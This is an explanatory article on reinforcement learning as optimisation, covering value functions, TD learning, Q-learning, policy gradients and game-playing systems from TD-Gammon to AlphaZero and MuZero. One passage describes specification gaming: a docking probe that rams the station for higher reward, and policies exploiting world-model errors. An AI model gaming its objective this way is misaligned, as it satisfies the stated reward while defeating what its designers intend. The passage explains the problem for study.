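# Machine learning as optimisation: learned solutions in games and navigation, and the gap between objective and intention

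## What a learning system is asked to optimise

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Most of it is a form of optimisation. A designer chooses a number that measures how well the program is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the program to improve that number. Engineers use the approach to find moves in board games, routes between planets, and control commands for aircraft and robots, because in all of these it is much easier to score an answer than to write one down.

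### Choices, objectives and constraints

An optimisation problem has a set of choices and an objective, which is a quantity that the designer wants to make as large or as small as possible. Most problems also have constraints, which rule out some choices. For example, a planner might have to pick a launch date for a spacecraft. The choices are the days of the next ten years, and the objective is the amount of fuel the trip burns, which the planner wants to minimise. A constraint might be that the spacecraft must arrive before its batteries wear out, which rules out any date that would make it arrive too late, however little fuel the trip would need.

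Launch dates that need little fuel come in clusters, because the planets line up favourably only every so often. A planner who starts from an arbitrary date and shifts it one day at a time, for as long as the fuel required keeps falling, will end up at the nearest local optimum, a date that no small change improves. The global optimum is the best date of all, and it may be years away, with a long stretch of much worse dates in between. With about 3,650 days to choose from, the planner can check them all. Most problems in games and navigation are far too large for that, so a search usually ends with a good answer and no proof that a better one doesn't exist.

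There is little reason to use learning if a formula gives the answer or a computer can check every option. Often there are too many options to check. A machine that picks one of two actions in each of 100 situations has 2^100 possible rules of behaviour, roughly 10^30, and backgammon has about 10^20 positions. Other problems have unknown dynamics. Nobody can write down exactly how the gusts around a building will push a drone, so there is no equation to solve, but an engineer can fly the drone (or a simulated one) and record what happens. In some problems, there is too little time to calculate. A lander has to correct its thrust many times a second, so it cannot spend an hour calculating between two commands. With learning, the long calculation is done in training, on the ground before launch, and the spacecraft carries only the finished network, which turns a sensor reading into a command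 almost at once.

### States, rewards and values

Unlike picking a launch date, playing a game or flying a route takes a chain of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to optimise such chains. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on theorem-proving software, defines it as an optimisation framework in which an agent learns how to decide through trial and error, with a reward as feedback. "Agent" here means only the part of the system that selects actions. Everything else is the environment, which for a robot usually includes its own motors and sensors, because the learned rule can send them commands but cannot change how they work.

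The state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A spacecraft's state must include velocity as well as position, because two craft at the same point with different velocities will be in different places a minute later. Real systems often observe less than the full state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) mentions a drone whose controller lacks exact information about where its users will move. In such cases, the controller may need to store earlier observations or estimate what it cannot observe.

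An action is anything the system can do in a state, such as a move, a turn or a burst of thrust. After each action, the environment changes to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the system receives a reward, which is a single number. A designer who wants a robot arm to be both quick and smooth must therefore put both on one scale, for instance +1 for every object in its place and a small deduction for every jerk, and decide how much jerkiness to accept for each object placed.

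Reinforcement learning maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards with the later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. With the same $\gamma$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

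The action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower return. Bista describes a drone with a low battery that provides network coverage and earns a high reward while it stays above a dense cluster of users. Leaving for the charging station would lower its immediate reward, so a controller that maximises only the next reward keeps it there, even though the drone may soon run out of power and end the mission.

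A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action, or to probabilities over its possible actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A value function gives the expected return from each state if the system follows a particular policy from there on. In practice the system has to estimate these values from experience.

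### A probe on its way to a station

Suppose a probe starts at waypoint A and must pass B and then C to reach a station. Each leg takes one step. The first two legs give no reward. Docking, the step from C to the station, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

The values are easiest to calculate backwards. From C, the next step gives a reward of 10 and nothing comes after it, so the value of C is 10. From B, the next step gives a reward of 0 and leaves the probe at C, so the value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From A, the next step gives a reward of 0 and leaves the probe at B, so the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The immediate reward is 0 at both A and B, so only the values show that B is the better position.

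The same backward step works in general. The best achievable value of a state, written $v_*(s)$, is

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \left[\, r + \gamma\, v_*(s') \,\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the state that follows. (If chance plays a part, the bracket becomes an average over the possible results.) This is the Bellman equation. Once the values are right, acting well needs very little foresight: in every state, take the action for which the bracket is largest.

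The values 10, 9 and 8.1 apply to a probe that always flies on. Suppose the probe can also hold position for one step at no reward, and its policy chooses between the two options with equal probability at every step. From C, the probe then has an even chance of docking and an even chance of still being at C one step later, so $v = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times v$, which gives a value of about 9.09. The values of the other waypoints are calculated in the same way.

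| Waypoint | Value if the probe always flies on | Value if it tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 9.09 |
| B | 9 | 7.44 |
| A | 8.1 | 6.09 |

The coin-tossing probe also docks eventually, and it loses value only because the discount reduces the value of a delayed reward. With $\gamma = 1$, a probe that held position for a thousand steps and then docked would score 10, the same as one that flew straight in. A designer who cares about speed has to include it in the objective, through a discount or a small penalty for each step.

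Anyone can solve this example by hand because the map is known. A learning system may start without the map and have to build its estimates from experience, correcting them after each run or step.

### Searching in training and searching when acting

The word "search" refers to two different computations. During training, an algorithm searches over policies by changing a network's weights to increase its return across all the situations it meets. Some methods follow reward signals step by step, while evolutionary algorithms keep the best of a population of candidates and vary them. When the trained system acts, it may also search over possible continuations from its current situation, and it typically discards most of the result once it has moved.

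The probe shows that deep search and good value estimates can substitute for each other, provided that the system can predict correctly what its actions will lead to. At A, with no value estimates, looking one step ahead finds only zeros, and the probe has to look three steps ahead to reach the 10. With the values from training, one step is enough because the table already holds a 9 for B.

A component that makes such predictions is called a model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts planning methods by when they use the model. Decision-time planning uses it to choose better actions while the system interacts with its environment. Background planning uses it between interactions to improve the system. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction and describes background planning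 as happening during training, where it produces a better policy or value function. Model-free methods learn from real or simulated experience and don't plan with a model.

Neither kind of planning is better everywhere, and the choice depends on the particular methods as well as the time available. A chess program may have minutes to examine many continuations before a move, while a landing burn leaves almost no time to plan. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two for domains that require fast responses, where one would expect background planning to do better. It did in the classical forms of both methods, but in the modern forms decision-time planning performed as well or better, both when the system had to learn its model while planning and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a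 changed task.

### Trying things out, or copying an expert

Before training, every estimate for the probe is zero. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate has to break a tie, and if it breaks the tie towards holding position, the probe holds for ever. Its return is zero, as estimated, so its experience never corrects the estimates. To get out of this, it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. Using the best action found so far is called exploitation.

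A common way to explore is to pick a random action on a small fraction of steps, say one in ten. Half of the probe's random actions would be to fly on, so it advances about once every 20 steps and docks for the first time after 60 steps on average. If every step of holding instead made the probe drift back to A, it would need three advances in a row by chance, and the average wait would rise to 8,420 steps. Rewards at the end of a long and fragile sequence are hard to find by chance, which is a large part of why reinforcement learning can need so much experience. Exploration also has drawbacks after the system has become good, since random actions lower the return, and on real hardware some of them break things. Much training therefore takes place in simulators.

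Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give the same action as a recorded expert in the same situation. Its objective is agreement with the recordings, so it needs no trial and error, and the designer doesn't have to write down a reward. If a human pilot had the habit of holding for one step at B before flying on, a clone that reproduced the pilot perfectly would have a perfect score on its own objective, but from A it would earn a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, where 8.1 was possible. Reinforcement learning can find the missing 0.81 because it scores actions by their consequences rather than by their agreement with the pilot's. A clone also has little data to guide it when a fault pushes the probe off the route, to places where the pilot never was.

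### The intention, the objective and the behaviour

That job is harder than it looks, even for the probe. The designer presumably wants the probe to dock without damaging itself or the station. The objective gives a reward of 10 for docking and discounts it for delay, but does not account for the speed of contact. If the probe can save steps by flying faster, and the docking latch closes even in a collision, then ramming the station yields a higher return than approaching gently. Bista describes the behaviour that results from a poorly designed reward as "mathematically optimal but practically wrong". Similarly, a designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, as a stand-in for playing well, may get a program that captures pieces but loses the game.

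A trained system may not maximise its objective. The probe that holds position for ever got stuck at a poor policy, and its reward was not at fault. A network may also do well throughout training by following a rule that matches the objective only there, such as steering towards the brightest light, and then go wrong when a brighter light appears.

The outcome the designer intends, the objective the designer wrote down and the behaviour that training produced can all differ. A bad result does not by itself show where the mismatch lies, and different mismatches need different repairs. More training or better exploration can bring the behaviour closer to the objective, but neither brings the objective closer to the intention. If the objective rewards ramming, a more thorough search is more likely to discover it. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies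 the stated objective without achieving the intended result.

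## Learning to play from reward alone

The values 10, 9 and 8.1 for the probe's waypoints came from working backwards over a known map. A system without a map can learn the same values by flying the route many times and correcting its estimates as it goes. It needs only the reward after each step, not a teacher or recorded flights.

### Correcting one estimate with the next

Temporal-difference (TD) learning changes the estimate for a state as soon as the system has seen the next one:

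$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the current estimate, $r$ is the reward for the step, and $V(s')$ is the estimate for the next state. The term in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes one more step of real experience. The step size $\alpha$ (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* describes a simpler version, the delta rule, which psychologists use to model human choices. The delta rule has no term for the next state, so it can only learn about immediate rewards.

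Suppose all estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the probe always flies on. On the first pass, the legs from A and B bring no reward and lead to states with an estimate of 0, so the estimates for A and B stay at 0. Docking from C brings a reward of 10, so the estimate for C moves halfway from 0 to 10, reaching 5. On the second pass, the leg from B leads to C, so the fresh estimate for B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and B moves halfway there, to 2.25. The estimate for A first changes on the third pass, when it rises to half of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01.

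| After pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Correct value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The reward's effect on the estimates spreads back by one waypoint per pass. The probe could instead wait until it docks and use the return it received, and then A's estimate would jump to 4.05 after a single pass. In a noisy environment this often works worse, because the full return includes all the randomness between A and the station, while the TD error includes the randomness of only one step. The drawback of TD learning is that its early corrections rely on estimates that are themselves wrong. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping.

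### From values to actions

State values are not enough to choose an action unless the system can predict where each action leads. Q-learning avoids the need for predictions by keeping a separate value, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each state. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, which trained a simulated navigator this way, gives the standard update, with the step size written here as $\alpha$:

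$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The maximum in Q-learning's update assumes that the system will take the best action next, even if it doesn't. Q-learning can therefore learn about good behaviour while the system follows a poor policy. For the coin-tossing probe, TD learning of state values gives C a value of around 9.09, which is correct for that policy. From the same experience, Q-learning arrives at 10 for flying on from C and 9 for holding there.

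Policy gradient methods skip the comparison of action values and adjust the policy directly. The algorithm moves the network's weights, $\theta$, in the direction that increases the average return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)\,]$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the system's experience. $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the expected result from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. For the coin-tossing probe at C, docking brings 10 compared with an expected 9.09, so its advantage is about +0.91. Holding is worth 0.9 × 9.09, or 8.18, so its advantage is about −0.91, and the update shifts probability from holding to docking. Policy gradients also suit actions such as a thrust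 level, which can take any value in a range, whereas Q-learning would have to find the best of infinitely many options at every step.

Many systems learn a value function and a policy together. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* uses one such method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), to train an agent that uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 board. The agent's network outputs a probability for each of the 49 tiles and an estimate of the future return, which the algorithm uses to calculate the advantage. An extra term in the objective favours randomness to keep the agent exploring.

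A policy gradient update can also change the policy too much. The advantages are estimated for the policy that collected the data, and they may no longer hold after a large change to the weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published by OpenAI researchers in 2017, discourages large changes to the policy in one round of updates. For each recorded action, it divides the new probability by the old one. Once this ratio has moved past a margin, commonly 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. For example, if an action with a probability of 0.5 turned out better than expected, there is no further gain from raising its probability above 0.6. The limit is soft, because updates for other actions can still push the probability past it.

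### Which move deserves the credit

A chess program that wins after 40 moves receives a single reward, so it is hard to tell which moves won the game. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest policy gradient method credits every move of a won game, including the blunders. The method still works, because blunders are more common in lost games, but it may need a great many games to learn the difference. A value function can detect a blunder when it happens. If the estimated chance of winning drops from 70% to 40%, the TD error at that move is negative, even if the opponent later blunders and loses.

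Learning from a large delayed reward is particularly difficult when players must first take losses to reach it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports a task in which players chose links through a network. To score above 2,000 points, they had to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. One of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered this strategy. A Q-learning program with a neural network found it within five minutes and reproduced it reliably, though it had trained for 20,000 epochs on 1,000 networks, far more practice than any participant had.

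Until an agent receives its first reward, it cannot tell which actions were useful, and value estimates that start at 0 stay there. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured this with DeepSea, a test in which the agent must make one exact sequence of left and right moves to reach the reward. Random moves succeed on average once in 4,096 attempts at depth 12 and once in 16,384 at depth 14. With 12,000 attempts per run, the A2C algorithm found the reward in all 15 runs at depth 12 and ended with a success rate of 89%. At depth 14 it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero. A few chance successes among thousands of failures were evidently not enough to change the policy permanently. Designers can add shaping rewards for intermediate progress, but these cause other problems.

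### Matchboxes, backgammon and Atari

In 1961, Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes. Michie, a British researcher, did not have ready access to a computer. Each box stood for one board position and held beads, with one colour for each possible move. Michie treated rotations and mirror images as the same position. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and played the move matching the bead that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each of these beads to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more, and after a loss, the operator kept the beads out. In a tournament against Michie, who played the optimal strategy, the machine began to draw consistently after about 20 games.

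The beads formed a policy, but the machine had no value function, so every move in a game got the same credit. Michie reduced this problem by putting four beads of each colour in the boxes for the opening and only one of each in the boxes for the machine's last choice. A loss could then remove a losing late move at once, but it barely changed the opening.

Backgammon has far too many positions to give each one its own box. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM developed TD-Gammon, which replaced the boxes with a neural network that estimated the chances of winning from any position. For each roll of the dice, the program tried every legal move and chose the one that led to the best estimate. TD learning then adjusted the network's weights. The program played both sides, so it needed no human games. The dice helped by forcing even a bad player into varied positions.

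TD learning brought the first version of TD-Gammon, which had only the raw board as input, to about the level of the best earlier programs after 300,000 games. Later versions searched slightly further ahead and also used features of the position that Tesauro designed by hand, so their strength came partly from his knowledge of backgammon. Version 2.1, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to the grandmaster Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices.

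In 2013, the AI company DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. Its deep Q-network (DQN) took the screen image of an Atari video game as input and output a value for each joystick action. According to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to NS-SHAFT Game Signal Control*, it outperformed earlier methods on six of seven games, using the same architecture for each.

Two additions made training stable enough to work. The first was a replay buffer. Successive screens are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit the latest scene and lose what it learned before, so DQN stored its experience and trained on random samples from it. The second was a target network, which DeepMind added in 2015. Every weight change also altered the estimates that served as targets, so DeepMind used an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to supply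 them. The 2015 version reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key before earning any points.

### A league of opponents

Self-play worked well for TD-Gammon and later for AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, but in some games it can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays mostly rock. Training against it produces a policy that plays paper, training against that produces one that plays scissors, and the next round brings back rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the win rate in training is high even though the policy makes no progress.

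The strategy game *StarCraft II* has many such cycles, in which one army composition beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar dealt with this by training in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. Its three main agents, one for each of the game's races, had to keep beating the old copies as well as each other, and they played most often against opponents they tended to lose to. The league also included exploiters, agents trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be good at the game in general. If it won with an early attack, the main agents had to learn a defence and retain it, because a copy of the exploiter stayed in the league.

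The league ran for 44 days and produced nearly 900 players. On the official game server, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its agents learned from human games as well as from reward. Behavioural cloning on 971,000 human games gave them their starting policy, and a penalty during reinforcement learning kept them from moving too far from it. With about 10^26 possible actions at every step and a win many minutes away, random play would hardly ever have found a sensible strategy to improve on.

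### Practising inside a learned model

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported Dreamer, a system that learns more from each real step. It trains three neural networks together. The world model compresses observations into a code and learns to predict the next code and reward for any action. The critic estimates returns, and the actor is the policy. Starting from remembered situations, the actor practises in the world model for up to 16 steps at a time, and the critic estimates the return from later steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly, without looking ahead.

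With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed PPO in each of eight groups of tasks, more than 150 tasks in all, and matched or exceeded most specialised methods. The result that drew most attention was in the video game *Minecraft*, where a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and must obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, without recordings of human play. It trained for nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier system, VPT, had needed recorded human play and 720 graphics processors for the same length of time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) had posted the result in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* two years before the *Nature* paper.

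The reward for each of the 12 items matters a great deal because it breaks the task into stretches short enough for Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to reach a diamond, which is 24,000 steps at Dreamer's rate, and a reward that far away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³², which is effectively zero. The researchers also sped up block breaking, because a policy that chooses at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps. The available actions included ready-made crafting commands. Dreamer found a diamond in every training run, but not in every game. Scientific American (2025) reported that it needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one.

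*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a system that trained without any practice in the real game. It learned its world model from a fixed set of recordings and trained its policy inside that model, using raw mouse and keyboard actions with no shortcut for crafting. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. A fixed sequence of prompts specified which item to pursue next, so it did not have to discover the order by trial and error. This approach is attractive for robotics because a half-trained policy never has to move a real machine. However, the policy can only be as good as the model, and may learn to exploit the model's errors.

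### Learning rules discovered by machine

TD learning, Q-learning and PPO are all learning rules that people wrote. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a machine could find such a rule from data. The rule was trained only on toy tasks, yet it achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much larger version with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a population of agents learns to play, each in its own environment, and a shared "meta-network" replaces the usual learning rule. It takes each agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. At first the meta-network is random, so its updates are useless. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform after these updates, calculates how a small change to the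 meta-network would have improved that performance, and makes the change.

The agents also produced predictions to which the researchers had assigned no meaning. Some of these came to forecast large rewards and how random the agent's own future choices would be. Disco57, the rule discovered from 57 Atari games, was also used to train new agents in environments that had played no part in its discovery. Disco103, discovered from 103 environments, did better still on benchmarks such as the dungeon game *NetHack*, and the researchers say their rules match or exceed the state of the art on a number of benchmarks. The method automates the design of the learning rule, but people still choose the objective by writing the scores that the outer loop raises.

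Disco103 also struggles when rewards are rare. In Luo's DeepSea tests, it solved most runs up to depth 12 and no further, the same limit as A2C and DQN. Luo also traced one of its apparent strengths to a difference in replay buffer size. When the actions in a simple catching game suddenly reversed, Disco103 recovered faster than DQN, whose larger buffer was full of experience from before the change. With buffers of equal size, DQN did slightly better.

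Several projects in 2026 have taken the idea in other directions. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of existing algorithms, including PPO and DQN, and kept the versions whose agents scored best. Scores rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, by a median of 84% for PPO. Much of the improvement reflects weak starting points, since the median gain was 2.6% on nine locomotion tasks where the search began from strong open-source code. Luck may also account for part of it, because the search picked each winner from five finalists using three training runs apiece, and results varied enormously. One evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on the same task with different random seeds. An advantage over the meta-network is that people can read the resulting code. Li and colleagues could see, for instance, that a disappointing program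 had kept most of its original parts.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced the human-designed training games with sixteen randomly generated neural environments. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, but it is unclear whether longer training would make it competitive. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines a condition that was absent from Disco103's discovery, in which a teammate is learning at the same time and so the best response keeps changing.

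## Combining trained networks with search: Go, chess and Stratego

TD-Gammon chose most of its moves by comparing its network's estimates one step ahead. Looking one step ahead is not enough in chess or Go, where a capture can look excellent but lose the game three moves later. Programs for these games search further before choosing a move, and the strongest use trained networks to decide which continuations to examine.

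Chess programs searched well long before they used networks. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used alpha-beta search, as did later programs such as Stockfish. The method assumes that each side will pick its best move, skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, and scores the position at the end of each remaining line with a formula that people designed. Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so two moves by each side give roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring a Go position either.

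DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used networks to narrow down moves and score positions. AlphaZero, a later program, did the same with a simpler design.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes a board position $s$ as input and has two outputs:

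$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

A single network outputs both a policy and a value function. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a vector containing a probability for every move, and the value $v$ estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero runs a series of simulations before each move, 800 during training, rather than simply playing the most probable move. The simulations build a tree of possible continuations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then updates the average value of every move on the path to include the new estimate. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but without the random play-outs that gave the method its name.

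The search has to decide which move each simulation should follow. It favours moves that have a high average value, that the network considers probable, or that it has rarely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule as a formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. In a slightly simplified form, the search follows the move with the largest

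$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search uses the opponent's values, so it favours replies that are good for the opponent.

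This example uses three of the possible moves in one position, with $c = 1.5$, $N = 100$ and values from 0 to 1.

| Move | $Q$ | $P$ | $n$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The third move has the lowest average and the lowest probability, yet the next simulation follows it. Its average comes from a single estimate, which may be wrong. If the new simulation also returns 0.45, the move's score drops to about 0.70. Two more results of 0.45 lower the score to 0.60, and the search returns to the first move. If the new simulation returns 0.85 instead, the third move's average rises to 0.65 and the search keeps visiting it.

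The constant matters relatively little. In MuZero the multiplier grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over the first 800 visits.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than a move's average value, because a move with only two visits can have a high average by luck. During training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits and adds noise to the network's probabilities at the current position, so that the games vary.

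Silver and colleagues suggest that this search suits neural networks better than alpha-beta does because it averages estimates over many positions, which lets some of the network's errors cancel out. Alpha-beta carries the estimate for the best-looking line back to the current position, and that estimate may be the one with the largest error.

### Training the network on the search

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game. For each position it stores $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that each move received, and after the game it adds the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

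$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. The third term discourages large weights, and its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.

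If the search in the example stopped at 100 visits, the three moves would have 80%, 19% and 1% of the visits. The network's probabilities, rescaled to these three moves, are 73%, 18% and 9%. The second term is then about 0.60, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.54 if the network's probabilities matched the search's visit shares.

The visit shares are usually better than the network's first guess because they include the results of looking ahead. Training teaches the network to make the improved choice immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses. The search also helps with credit assignment because it gives the network a separate target for every position.

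Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 to train the networks. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours and surpassed the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The shogi version beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

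Chess programmers objected to the match conditions, which gave each program exactly one minute per move and Stockfish only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under tournament time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

The three games used the same algorithm, but each had its own trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

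### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Each program in this line needed less help from people than the one before.

| Program | What it no longer needed |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | A hand-designed formula for scoring positions |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, and play-outs to the end of the game |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go's symmetries, and separate tuning for each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game during search |

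AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo scored positions by combining a value network's estimate with the results of fast play-outs to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero dropped both the imitation and the play-outs. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the symmetry of Go, whose rules stay the same if a player rotates or reflects the board. DeepMind used this to turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero does not use it. AlphaZero also updates a single network continually, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a new network could generate training games only after it had beaten the previous best by a margin of 55%.

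All three programs need the rules to search, because they have to know which position follows each move. Board games have known rules, and tree search for space routes can rely on the laws of orbital motion, but the requirement is a problem for a robot among objects that nobody has modelled.

MuZero learns its own model from experience. Like Dreamer's world model, it turns what it observes into an internal code and predicts the next code and reward for any action. Another part of the network predicts the policy and value from any code. The search works as in AlphaZero, except that it moves from code to code. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the codes only to lead to correct predictions of rewards, values and the search's choices, not to reproduce the board, so the network can ignore details that don't affect the decision.

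The environment still gives MuZero the legal moves in the actual position and the result at the end of the game. Inside the search, MuZero has no list of legal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. A search may run past the end of a game, where the network is trained to repeat the final value.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero with a smaller network. Its learned model also remained reliable in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier system, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero played Atari well even with one simulation, which means following the policy network directly, so the network had evidently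 learned much from the search by the end of training. Researchers have since looked for signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

Search during training was more important. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

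### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project and was in Seoul for the match. He recalled that players learn from childhood to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which concedes more territory along the side, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match to the others paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move.

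DeepMind's researchers later said that the network trained on human games had assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to a human playing there. The selection rule gives almost no bonus to a move with such a low probability, so the search could only have chosen it because the positions after it scored well.

AlphaGo Zero went through a longer version of the same process. Go players have refined standard corner sequences, called joseki, over many centuries. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered them and later abandoned some in favour of its own. Silver says professionals now study and play the new ones. Marc Lanctot, another member of the AlphaGo team, cites Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human play improved after such programs appeared.

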